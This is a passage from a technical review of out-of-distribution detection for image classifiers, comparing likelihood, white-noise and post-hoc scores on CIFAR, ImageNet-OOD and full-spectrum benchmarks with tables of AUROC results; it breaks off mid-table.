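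A single lag with a correlation of 0.1, which is too weak to notice by eye, adds 3,072 × 0.1² ≈ 31 to Q. In white noise, the square of the measured correlation averages about 1/d, so each lag adds only about 1 on average. Wang and colleagues used the 12 lags up to 1,200 that are multiples of 96, the number of values in a row, because these compare a pixel with the ones directly below it. White noise therefore gives a Q of about 12, with a standard deviation of about 5, and one lag with a correlation of 0.1 raises it to about 43.

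The typicality test from the previous section instead checks whether an image's likelihood, or the length of its noise vector, has the usual size. Suppose the residuals alternate between two numbers, a and b, with a² + b² = 2. Their squares add up to exactly d, as they should for an inlier, so a test of length accepts the image. But the autocorrelation at lag 2 is 1, which alone would add 3,072 to Q.

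The first step can use any predictor, and Wang and colleagues tried three. One was a deep autoregressive network, which predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. Another was a linear model, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones. This amounts to fitting one Gaussian to all the pixels, which captures only each pixel's average value and how each pair of pixels varies together. The third applied the linear method to the residuals of a VAE, which are what remains after subtracting the VAE's reconstruction from the image.

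### A linear model on the standard benchmarks

The AUROCs below come from six of the usual pairs, with the training set named first.

| Score | CIFAR-10 v faces | CIFAR-10 v SVHN | Faces v CIFAR-10 | Faces v SVHN | Tiny ImageNet v CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet v SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, linear model | 0.77 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| White-noise test, linear model | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
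| White-noise test, deep autoregressive model | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

The likelihood paradox appears even with a single Gaussian (first row), so it does not depend on anything specific to deep networks. With the white-noise test in place of likelihood (second row), the same Gaussian scores between 0.90 and 0.99 on five of the six pairs and outscores the deep network on those five.

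A model that uses only averages and covariances cannot represent a dog or a digit. If such a model nearly solves a benchmark, a high score there is not evidence that a detector recognises content. This does not establish what a better detector uses, however. On CIFAR-10 against faces, the deep network reaches 0.97 and the linear version only 0.67, so the deep network must use something beyond linear structure, although that could still be texture.

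Ahmed and Courville had found much the same with an even cruder model. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the individual pixel values of CIFAR-10, one colour channel at a time, ignoring how pixels are arranged. The mixture's average precision, which is higher when a detector catches outliers with fewer false alarms, was 97% or more on four of five standard outlier sets. The fifth set, cropped patches of scene photographs, was mostly uniform in colour, and a score based on edge strength reached about 87.5% on it. When they held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time as the outlier, the mixture's average precision was 11%, roughly what guessing gives when one test image in ten is an outlier.

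According to *CSI* (2020), the resized versions of the LSUN scenes and of ImageNet, then among the most popular outlier sets, were easy to detect because faulty image processing had added artificial noise. A score that measured only how smoothly neighbouring pixels vary could detect them, but it stopped working on sets rebuilt without the fault.

### CIFAR-100 with the overlapping classes removed

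Wang and colleagues built a matched test with CIFAR-10 as the inliers and part of CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Both datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, so differences in how the images were collected and downsized should be small. Wang's team removed 11 of CIFAR-100's 20 groups of classes, covering vehicles and every creature except insects, so that no outlier could be mistaken for a CIFAR-10 animal or vehicle. The remaining classes include flowers, furniture and trees.

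The linear white-noise test's AUROC fell to 0.60 and the autoregressive version's to 0.58. No other score from these two models exceeded 0.61. Wang and colleagues put the 95% interval for their AUROCs at ±0.011 or less, so sampling error cannot explain the drop, though that interval does not cover variation between training runs. With an autoregressive model, a likelihood ratio against a model trained on noise-perturbed images fell even further, from at least 0.79 on nine of ten generic outlier sets to 0.45 on the matched set.

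The version using VAE residuals still scored 0.84 with 64 hidden variables and 0.80 with 512. Wang and colleagues took this to confirm that such models can distinguish images with clearly different semantics.

Their own figures give a reason to doubt that reading, because the same VAE test scored only 0.64 and 0.61 on CIFAR-10 against faces. Faces are as foreign to CIFAR-10's ten classes as flowers are, and they also come from a different source, so a test that responded to unfamiliar objects should detect them at least as easily. A more likely explanation is that Q measures how much structure the VAE fails to reconstruct, which depends on the picture. The VAE may reconstruct most of the structure in a smooth, centred face but miss much of it in leaves and petals.

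### Blended images from one generator

The second matched design uses generated images instead of photographs. BigGAN is a network that generates pictures of a requested ImageNet class, which it takes as a list of 1,000 numbers, one per class. Wang and colleagues set two of these numbers to one half each to generate blends, for example of a bus and a vending machine. The blends were the inliers, and ordinary generated buses and vending machines were the outliers. They hand-picked class pairs with similar backgrounds, generated 200,000 images for each set-up, then cropped and shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels.

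The table compares the matched CIFAR test with the three blends. The VAE is the one with 64 hidden variables, and the complexity correction subtracts an image's compressed size, as Serrà and colleagues proposed.

| Score | CIFAR-100 subset | Sea snake and electric ray | Bus and vending machine | Elephant and magpie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-noise test, linear | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| White-noise test, autoregressive | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
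| White-noise test, VAE residuals | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Likelihood, autoregressive | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Likelihood, VAE | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Complexity correction, VAE | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The ranking of the tests changes from column to column. VAE likelihood, which is useless on the CIFAR-100 subset, beats the white-noise test on the last two blends. The complexity correction is best on elephants and magpies, but with the autoregressive model it falls to 0.48 on buses and vending machines. There the outliers compress slightly less well than the inliers, the reverse of what the correction assumes.

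### How far matching goes

Using one source for both sets reduces the low-level differences but does not eliminate them. In the bus column, the clearest example, one generator produced every image and the backgrounds are similar, yet a linear model still separates the sets at 0.76, the same score as the deep autoregressive model. Blending may be part of the cause, because BigGAN was not trained on the halfway setting and may produce artefacts there.

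Held-out classes from a single dataset have the same weakness. Ahmed and Courville point out that ringneck snakes are small, so people usually photograph them in their hands, while race cars usually appear on race tracks. A detector could rely on the hand or the track instead of the snake or the car. They therefore hold out each class in turn and average the results, so that no single quirk decides the outcome. Wang and colleagues tried one CIFAR split and three blends, enough to show that the ranking of tests is unstable but too few to show which test is generally best at detecting new content.

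The paper was accepted at NeurIPS 2020, and its published reviews identify further limits. The experiments cover only images, and one reviewer asked how far the results depend on the particular autoregressive model. The reviewer also suggested using CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same ten classes, as an outlier set. It would have been a useful control, because a detector of new content should not separate it from CIFAR-10. The meta-reviewer called the work a "borderline paper" and recommended a comparison with the typicality test on single images.

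Wang and colleagues argued that because a good test can be built from these models, the models are in some sense well calibrated, and the fault lies with using raw likelihood. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) made the most serious criticism in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, where they reply that such tests may only compensate for errors in the fitted model, which should give house numbers no density.

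Their arithmetic shows how small the error can be. Suppose the inliers are a million equally likely images and the outliers are 10,000 others. A model that moves 1% of its probability from the inliers to the outliers gives each outlier a probability of one in a million and each inlier 0.99 in a million. Every outlier then ranks above every inlier, but the model's average log-likelihood on inliers falls only from −13.82 to −13.83, a difference that ordinary training would barely penalize.

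They also show that good detection is weak evidence of a good model. They used a trained Glow model as the true inlier distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model, an imperfect copy of the first, separated celebrity faces from those samples with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the first model's true density.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues themselves lends this some support. They generated the inliers with a VAE, so that they could estimate the true density of any image, and made outliers that should have a higher density than the inliers. They then trained an autoregressive model and an energy-based model on 80,000 samples. Both ranked the outliers higher, but the energy-based model's scores for the two groups overlapped much more than they should have. Wang and colleagues concluded that density estimates far from the training data are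 intrinsically unreliable. This dispute is about why likelihood fails, and the linear model succeeds on the standard benchmarks whichever side is right.

### Later tests

Other generative models show the same gap between the two kinds of benchmark. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) trained five models of three types on CIFAR-10 and computed six scores from each, including one that combines typicality with the gradient of the likelihood. The best scores reached 0.87 against SVHN, but all thirty fell between 0.51 and 0.60 against CIFAR-100. They used all of CIFAR-100, including the classes that resemble CIFAR-10's, which makes the task somewhat harder than the filtered version.

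Diffusion models have a related problem when the score is reconstruction error, which is how badly the model restores an image after noise is added. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) show in *DUO* that a model trained only on faces restores house numbers plausibly. They split the average error gap between outliers and inliers into two parts. The first is the mismatch between the two distributions, which is never negative. The second is how much harder the outliers are to denoise, which is negative when the outliers are simple and can be negative enough to give them the lower error. Their detector adds a second score that measures how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the input.

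*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) still uses the matched CIFAR design. It filters CIFAR-100 down to 50 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, such as flowers, fruit and household items, to test for semantic shift alone.

The larger change since 2020 has been to model an encoder's features instead of pixels. An encoder is a network, usually pretrained on a very large image collection, that turns an image into a list of numbers, its features. The reason for the change, according to *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025), is that images in pixel space cluster by colour, brightness and texture, so two pictures of the same thing can lie far apart.

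*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) tests the effect of this change. It fits the same kind of diffusion density model to CIFAR-10 features from three encoders, so the models differ mainly in their features. It then scores CIFAR-100, which contains new classes, and CIFAR-10C, which contains the CIFAR-10 classes with added blur, noise and similar corruption.

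| Encoder | CIFAR-100 (new classes) | CIFAR-10C (damaged images of known classes) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| CLIP | 0.83–0.84 | 0.89–0.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.70–0.77 | 0.93–0.98 |

DINOv2's training makes its features insensitive to image damage, so a density model fitted to them nearly ignores it. ResNet-50's features keep more texture, and the pattern reverses. The choice of encoder therefore largely determines which kind of difference the detector responds to. The 0.96 also depends heavily on the encoder's pretraining on other images, so it should not be treated as something a density model learned from CIFAR-10 alone.

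Bhuyan found that developers can anticipate this without any outliers by blurring inliers, adding noise, and measuring how far their average log-likelihood drops. These drops ranked the six models (two per encoder) in exactly the order of their scores on CIFAR-10C. Bhuyan's combined detector flags an image that is unusual according to any one encoder, and it scores at least 0.94 on new classes, damaged images, textures and house numbers. This is a strength if all of these should raise an alarm, but a defect if damaged images of known classes should pass.

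Wang and colleagues had reached a similar position from the matched tests. They suggest that future detectors may have to be designed for each problem, using prior knowledge of the likely outliers. Although they call for benchmarks that test semantics, they make an exception in a footnote for radiographs from different medical sites, whose low-level differences can influence a diagnostic model. They write that detecting these differences can be of practical interest. A benchmark matched by source would exclude such differences.

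## Classifier-based detectors tested on ImageNet with the two shifts separated

Post-hoc detectors need only a trained classifier, not a density model. Researchers have tested them mainly on ImageNet, whose parent collection has thousands of other classes gathered in the same way as the training classes. A benchmark can therefore change the objects while keeping the image source nearly constant.

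### What a post-hoc detector computes

A classifier turns an image x into a list of features z, and then into one raw output per class, the logits f₁ to f_K. Three standard scores use these numbers:

MSP(x) = max_i exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Energy(x) = log Σ_j exp(f_j)

Mahalanobis(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

In the last formula, μ_c is the average feature vector for the training images of class c, and V is the covariance of the features around those averages. Multiplying by V⁻¹ makes distance count for less in directions where the training features vary a lot. For all three scores, a low value indicates an outlier.

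Two images can have the same MSP but different energy scores. Suppose a three-class network gives one image the logits 12, 9 and 9, and another 5, 2 and 2. MSP is 0.91 for both because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, but the energy score is 12.1 for the first and 5.1 for the second. This matters because unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features, and therefore smaller logits. Wang, Vaze and Han saw this pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on bird photographs, and they call scores that use the size of the outputs "magnitude-aware". Energy is one such score, and Max-Logit, the largest f_i, is another.

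KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images instead of to class averages. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing a score, while ASH deletes most features. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie from the training features' main directions of variation. Max-Cosine compares only the directions of the feature vector and the class weights.

### How ImageNet-OOD was built

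The benchmark by Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky uses ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, as its training set. Its outliers come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the 1,000 classes came from. The classes in both are entries in WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific.

Earlier benchmarks had also taken outliers from ImageNet-21K, but some of these were not really outliers. ImageNet-O, for example, includes "pastry dough" although "dough" is a training class. Yang and colleagues therefore filtered the candidates in several steps:

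1. They removed the training classes and everything directly above or below them in the tree. "Frozen dessert" goes, because it includes ice cream.
2. They removed everything under "organism", where the tree is unreliable. "Herbivore" contains photographs of cattle, a training class, but WordNet doesn't link the two.
3. They removed classes that fall within a broader reading of a training class, a problem discussed below.
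4. They compared the rest by eye. Checking all 5,074 remaining classes against 1,000 training classes would have taken about five million comparisons, so they checked only classes that share a direct parent with a training class. This left 13,831 pairs. They dropped look-alikes such as viola and violin, or "aqualung" and "scuba diver", since nearly every picture of either shows a diver wearing the apparatus.

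The selection took 20 hours, and a final review for mislabelled images took another six. The resulting dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes, including fried eggs and capacitors. Because of the second step, it contains no new animals or plants, so it does not test whether a detector would notice an unfamiliar species.

### Gains that disappear

Yang and colleagues ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks and averaged the AUROCs, given here as percentages. They also used OpenImage-O, a hand-checked set of new classes from a different photograph collection, for comparison. In the table's third column, sketches of the training classes are inliers and ImageNet-OOD images are outliers. The last column is for failure detection, so misclassified ImageNet photographs count as outliers too.

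| Detector | Photographs v OpenImage-O | Photographs v ImageNet-OOD | Sketches v ImageNet-OOD | Failure detection, with ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 84.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 | 83.1 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 38.0 | 84.8 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 41.8 | 81.0 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 | 82.5 |
| ReAct | 82.7 | 63.4 | 36.9 | 65.7 |
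| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 | 65.9 |
| KNN | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 | 55.0 |

ASH-B, a version of ASH, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but loses to it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's lead over MSP falls from 4.3 points to zero. Yang and colleagues give the best remaining gain as 0.7 points, for Max-Logit, in their text, but their table shows Max-Cosine 0.9 points ahead of MSP. By either figure, years of work on post-hoc scores improved on MSP, the 2016 baseline, by less than one point on ImageNet-OOD.

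The two outlier sets also contain different classes, so part of the drop could come from ImageNet-OOD having harder ones. However, harder classes alone would not obviously erase one detector's lead over another. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the detectors disagreed most with MSP and found that ViM tended to flag texture-like pictures, while ASH-B tended to flag pictures containing text. OpenImage-O has more images of an unfamiliar kind, which would explain why these detectors gain there.

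### Known objects that look more foreign than new ones

The third column of the table is the most damaging for the detectors because every one scores below 50. This means they usually rate a sketch of a known class as more outlying than a photograph of a new class, and KNN does so in about 74% of pairs. The results are similar for ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of known classes. MSP scores 48.0 on it, and the others score between 35.0 and 46.2. On ImageNet-C, which contains photographs corrupted by blur, noise and similar effects, the scores range from 39.7 for KNN to 55.5 for MSP.

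Yang and colleagues controlled for the possibility that sketches are further from ordinary photographs than ImageNet-OOD images are. They used a separate network, trained on another dataset, to measure each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet-1K neighbour. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by that distance and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC. At equal distance, energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions more easily than the new classes. For energy, the intercepts were about 0.86 for renditions and 0.77 for new classes, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. For MSP, the intervals overlapped.

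In one example, a classifier recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and all the detectors rated the image more normal than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on the ostrich, which changed neither the label nor the prediction. The classifier was still 98% confident, and MSP still rated the image more normal than 95.3% of ImageNet-OOD, but the figure fell to 83.7% for energy and to about 61% for ViM and ReAct.

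A further check used five untrained networks with random weights. No image is in-distribution for such a network, so detection scores computed from it should give an AUROC of 50%, and on ImageNet-OOD they did. But the detectors consistently rated blurred photographs as outliers and noisy ones as inliers, and they also tended to rate the renditions as inliers. A network's architecture alone can therefore produce a response to blur, though the check doesn't measure how much of a trained network's response comes from this source. The 50% AUROC on ImageNet-OOD supports the claim that this dataset matches ImageNet-1K in low-level statistics.

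Yang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of ImageNet-OOD images, then counted how many correctly classified images it also rejected.

| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Damaged photographs (ImageNet-C) | Renditions (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18% | 54% | 42% |
| Energy | 19% | 67% | 61% |
| ViM | 22% | 85% | 69% |
| Mahalanobis | 59% | 92% | 80% |

MSP and energy discard about the same share of correctly classified images on ordinary photographs, so a developer who tested only on those would see no reason to prefer either. After a change in image quality, energy discards two-thirds of the images the classifier gets right.

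### Why MSP leads in failure detection

MSP is the best of the nine detectors in every failure-detection test, although its lead on OpenImage-O is less than one point. This is odd, because Max-Logit beats it at detecting new classes, and new classes count as failures too.

Yang and colleagues explain the contradiction by splitting the AUROC. A classifier gets some known images right and others wrong, so

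AUROC = a × AUROC(correct v new) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect v new)

where a is the classifier's accuracy. For MSP the two parts are 86.9 and 54.7, and for Max-Logit they are 86.3 and 61.8. With an accuracy of 76%, which is typical of a standard ResNet-50, this gives 79.2 for MSP and 80.4 for Max-Logit. Max-Logit's advantage comes entirely from the second part. It is slightly worse at separating new classes from images the classifier gets right, but it gives more normal scores to the known images that the classifier gets *wrong*.

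This is an improvement for new-class detection, because a misclassified dog still belongs to a known class. But Max-Logit is worse at catching errors, separating correct from incorrect classifications of known images with an AUROC of 77.7, compared with 86.4 for MSP. The next section discusses whether detectors should be judged on catching errors at all.

### Separate benchmarks for the two shifts

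Wang, Vaze and Han reached some of the same findings with a different evaluation. They count covariate shift as something to detect, so they score it separately instead of comparing it with new classes.

For new classes they use the Semantic Shift Benchmark, from an earlier paper by Vaze and colleagues. Its ImageNet part also takes unseen classes from ImageNet-21K, split into an easy and a hard group. Other parts use finer categories. In one, for example, the classifier trains on some of the 200 species in a bird dataset and the others are held out. The hard held-out species share more visual attributes with the training species than the easy ones do. For covariate shift they use ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and the Waterbirds photographs, and treat the changed images as outliers.

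The AUROCs below are for a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way.

| Score | New classes, easy | New classes, hard | Damaged photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.2 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 80.5 |
| Max-Logit | 80.3 | 75.1 | 67.9 | 86.7 |
| Energy | 79.8 | 75.0 | 68.1 | 87.0 |

Wang and colleagues recommend the magnitude-aware scores, which is reasonable if a detector should flag both shifts. But the gains are all in the last two columns. Using the size of the logits makes a detector more sensitive to damage and drawing style but hardly changes its ability to recognise a new class. This agrees with ImageNet-OOD, although the two teams draw opposite practical conclusions.

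Their other main result is that Outlier Exposure nearly solves the small benchmarks but mostly hurts detection on ImageNet. The method trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on a large set of auxiliary outliers. For a CIFAR-10 network scored by MSP, it raised the average AUROC over six outlier sets from 93.4 to 98.6. On ImageNet, averaged over all the tests of both shifts, ordinary training with Max-Logit scored 82.7, while Outlier Exposure scored 78.9 with the scene photographs of Places and 71.5 with 15 million varied web photographs.

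To find out why, Wang and colleagues looked up each test outlier's nearest neighbours among all the training images. In the small benchmarks, the neighbours were auxiliary images, so the 300,000 random pictures used in training already included things that looked like the test outliers. On ImageNet, the neighbours were often not auxiliary images, and across datasets the detection score fell as the distance between auxiliary images and test outliers grew. The CIFAR-10 network also fell short of its earlier score when they trained it with the 15 million web photographs instead of the 300,000 pictures. The near-perfect results on small benchmarks therefore depend partly on auxiliary images that resemble the test outliers. A hospital using the same method would need to guess which unfamiliar diseases and machines it would encounter.

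Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a classifier should ideally cope with covariate shift, and that a detector which rejects every changed image throws away correct answers. Their Outlier-Aware Accuracy puts both concerns into one number. At a given threshold,

OAA = (accepted images classified correctly + rejected outliers that the classifier would have got wrong) / all images

Suppose a test has 60 ordinary images and 40 blurred ones, and the classifier gets 50 of the ordinary images and 20 of the blurred ones right. Accepting everything gives 70 correct outcomes out of 100. Rejecting all the blurred images also gives 70, because it avoids 20 errors but loses 20 correct answers. A detector that rejected only the 20 misclassified blurred images would score 90.

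Averaged over all thresholds, MSP scored 0.661, Max-Logit 0.658 and energy 0.655, so MSP again ranks first when correct answers count. The differences are tiny, and the average includes thresholds nobody would use, but the ranking is the reverse of the one Wang and colleagues obtained from AUROC.

### Can the two shifts be separated at all?

All of these tests assume that a difference is either semantic or covariate. The cat shown to a dog-and-vehicle classifier casts doubt on that, because you can't tell from the photograph whether the cat is a new class or an unusual animal.

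Yang and colleagues deal with this in the third filtering step. For every pair of training classes, they find the closest common ancestor in WordNet, and then raise each class to the level just below one of these ancestors, so "dog" might become "animal". They exclude every candidate that falls under a broadened class. This keeps ambiguous cases out of the benchmark, but a deployed classifier will still receive them.

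Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, go further and call the question of what counts as an outlier a sorites paradox, like asking how many grains can be removed from a heap before it stops being one. Some benchmarks treat "African bush elephant" as an outlier to "African elephant", or an athlete as an outlier even when the picture also shows a T-shirt, which is a training class. Their IS-OOD benchmark replaces the yes-or-no label with degrees of semantic and low-level difference.

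To measure the two shifts, they use CLIP, a network trained to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. They rotate the features with a matrix and treat the first half as semantic and the second half as covariate. They train the matrix on text alone, because the subject and style of a phrase are easy to change separately. They then apply it to images and measure how far each ImageNet-21K image lies from its neighbours in ImageNet-1K in each half. Dividing each of the two distances into eight levels gives 64 subsets.

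As a check, Long and colleagues classified ImageNet-1K images using each half of the features separately. Accuracy was 67.5% with the semantic half, close to the 70.1% with the full features, and 7.3% with the covariate half. The 7.3%, which they call extremely low, is about 70 times the accuracy of random guessing among 1,000 classes, so the covariate half carries some information about the object.

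The subsets also vary greatly in size. Almost half a million images have the lowest level of both shifts, while none combine the lowest semantic level with the highest covariate level. Long and colleagues had to leave out the emptiest subsets. Even among 11.6 million photographs, images of nearly familiar things in very unfamiliar styles are rare, so the two shifts largely occur together.

With a ResNet-50, most detectors improved steadily as semantic shift increased. MSP gained 5.6 AUROC points per level and KNN gained 6.6. Detection usually fell as covariate shift increased, by about 2 points per level for both MSP and KNN, probably because poor or unusual images make it harder for the network to extract the features that distinguish a new object. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on most detectors, which seems to contradict ImageNet-OOD. The exceptions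 were GradNorm, which uses gradients, and RankFeat, which uses a modified feature matrix. They gained only about 1 point per semantic level.

Much of the conflict comes from how much the images vary. Photographs in ImageNet-21K differ little in style, and one level on the semantic axis is not the same amount of change as one level on the covariate axis. When Long and colleagues generated new images in 51 styles, such as papercut and stained glass, the covariate effect changed sign for many detectors. On these images, the Mahalanobis score gained 2.9 points per covariate level and 2.7 per semantic level, so it responded to style at least as strongly as to content. Long and colleagues suspect that the generator also left traces that made the images easier to detect in general.

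### Letting the training labels decide

The same group offers a different answer to the cat problem, which is that the labels decide. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, start with classes whose inputs form Gaussian clouds around centres μ₁ to μ_k, and define

S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μ_{k−1} − μ_k}

This Semantic Difference Space contains every direction in which the training classes differ, and the covariate space contains every direction at right angles to it. Suppose one class is centred on (2, 1), the other on (−2, 1), and a group of outliers on (2, 100). The classes differ only horizontally, so the Semantic Difference Space is the horizontal axis. Long and colleagues prove that, under their training assumptions, a trained linear classifier puts no weight on the vertical direction. It therefore gives the outliers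 the same outputs as the first class, however far up they lie.

A simulation with four classes in four dimensions supported this. With MSP, AUROCs were about 50 to 52 for outliers that differed only in the covariate space and 78 to 80 for those that also differed within S. The result applies only to scores computed from the classifier's outputs. A distance computed on the raw inputs would easily detect the point at (2, 100), so Long and colleagues left such detectors out of the simulation.

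They then tested real photographs and drawings, changing the labels while keeping the type of image the same. One dataset, DomainNet, has 350 kinds of object in six styles, and the other consists of ImageNet's dog breeds. The table gives the AUROC of MSP.

| What the classifier learned to separate | New objects | New style (quick line drawings) | New dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 objects, each in five styles | 75.1 | 80.4 | – |
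| The five styles | 51.4 | 94.8 | – |
| "Dog" and 99 other classes | 81.1 | – | 51.4 |
| 100 dog breeds | 95.2 | – | 74.0 |

A network trained with one label for all dogs cannot detect a new breed, and none of the 15 detectors tested scored above 53 on this task. When the breeds had separate labels, most scored 70 or more. By this account, the cat is a new class if the training labels made the network learn what distinguishes one animal from another. This is more useful than a fixed rule because the boundary can be tested for each classifier.

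That explanation does not fully account for the results. Style should lie outside the Semantic Difference Space of an object classifier, yet MSP detects the line drawings with an AUROC of 80.4, and the classifier labels only 14.5% of them correctly. When clip art is the unfamiliar style, the classifier's accuracy is 61.7%, close to its 70.8% on familiar styles, and MSP's AUROC is only 53.0. Infographics fall in between, with an accuracy of 21.9% and an AUROC of 76.2. Across these styles, MSP's AUROC rises as the classifier's accuracy falls. Three styles are too few to establish a rule, and KNN follows the pattern less closely, since it detects clip art with an AUROC of 73.7.

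Long and colleagues found a similar problem on ImageNet-1K. They trained a linear probe on a ResNet-50's features to separate inliers from half of an outlier set, then tested it on the other half. This measures how much information about the difference the features contain, whether or not any detector uses it. The probe scored 98.7 on damaged photographs and 96.4 on renditions, so the features retain much information about style and damage. They suggest that training let unintended factors into the Semantic Difference Space. That may be true, but if any difference a classifier responds to counts as semantic after the fact, the definition can no longer be used to predict anything. It is a better description of what an ideally trained classifier would ignore than of what real classifiers ignore.

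On the hard group of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the probe scored 96.8, compared with 77.2 for the best of ten detectors. The features therefore contain the information needed to recognise these new classes, but none of the post-hoc scores fully extracts it without examples of the outliers. ImageNet-V2, a new collection of photographs of the same 1,000 classes, serves as a control. The probe scored only 66.5 on it and the detectors 54 to 59, as expected if little has changed.

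### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers increasingly report both kinds of shift for the same detector. *TASTE* (2026) tests new datasets, corruption, geometric distortion and deliberate attacks separately, and finds that performance varies substantially between them. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes a full-spectrum test on ImageNet, where detectors should accept changed images of known classes as in-distribution. Its method performed about as well as similar ones, and a version of ASH performed best.

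Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead treat both shifts as outliers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another network's activations with a few active units, each ideally standing for one concept. Their detector, SAID, uses a separate sparse autoencoder for each of several layers of a classifier. For a new image, it compares the active units in each layer with the average pattern for the predicted class, then averages the similarity over the layers.

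SAID has the best average AUROC on both kinds of shift, with both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On the transformer, it averages 92.4 over eight sets of new classes, against 89.4 for the best of seven other methods. But the gain comes from easy sets. SAID scores 95.3 on textures and 98.6 on handwritten digits, where a variant of the Mahalanobis score gets 89.3 and 91.4. On the hard group of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, both methods score 72.6. With the ResNet-50, SAID scores 64.3 on that group, against 72.5 for Max-Logit.

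Differences between layers help explain this pattern. Corrupted photographs and textures were easiest to distinguish from ordinary photographs in the earlier layers, while renditions and NINCO, a hand-checked set of new classes, were easiest to distinguish in the final layer. Using earlier layers therefore makes a detector more sensitive to image quality, which helps only if the detector should flag a blurred photograph of a known object.

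The largest improvement on matched new classes has come from better encoders. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) gives a large CLIP model two lists of words, one describing the training images and one describing other things. It builds the first list by clustering the training images and naming each cluster by a vote among its images. An image's score is the share of its total similarity to the two lists that comes from the first. On ImageNet-OOD, this method reached 91.5, and a plain version of MSP on CLIP's similarities to the class names reached 89.7. The best detector on Yang and colleagues' convolutional networks had reached 80.7.

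As with DINOv2 on CIFAR-100, some of that gain probably comes from pretraining, since CLIP's captioned training images likely included many of the "new" classes. Model size also matters. With a smaller CLIP model, ClusterMine scored 76.3 on the hard group of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, about the same as the best detector on a ResNet-50.

Adaloglou and colleagues also replaced the inliers with changed images of known classes, and averaged the results over six sets of new classes. With sketches as inliers, the AUROC was 92.5, only two points below the 94.6 for ordinary photographs, so detectors of this kind no longer routinely mistake a drawing of a known object for a new object. With damaged photographs as inliers, the AUROC was lower, at 88.9. When the threshold is set to accept 95% of the inliers, the detector also accepts 25% of the new-class images if the inliers are ordinary photographs,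 and 49% if they are damaged ones.

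## Should a change that leaves the label intact count as an outlier?

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject a damaged photograph of a known object. They have proposed four ways to handle the pneumonia radiograph from another hospital: accept it, report the change of source as a separate finding, flag it only if the classifier misreads it, or choose among these according to the application.

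### Accepting the shifted image

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make the best-known case for accepting images whose label is unchanged. They argue that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training data, and that a benchmark undermines this aim when it rewards a detector for rejecting familiar objects in new conditions. Zhang and colleagues add that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. They also point out that a system usually withholds a prediction when the detector flags an image, so rejecting the blurry dog wastes whatever robustness the classifier has.

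Full-spectrum tests therefore count such images as inliers. In Yang, Zhou and Liu's digit benchmark, the classifier learns from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The inliers are 10,000 MNIST test images, 9,298 handwritten digits from USPS and 26,032 house-number digits from SVHN. The near-OOD outliers are letters from typefaces and pictures of clothing.

The AUROCs below are for the ordinary and full-spectrum versions of several tests. The ImageNet figures for MSP and MOS come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for ASH and RAS come from *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

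| Training data and outliers | Score | Ordinary test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST v letters and clothing | MSP | 96.1 | 36.1 |
| | Energy | 99.5 | 31.6 |
| | First-layer style only | 99.8 | 70.3 |
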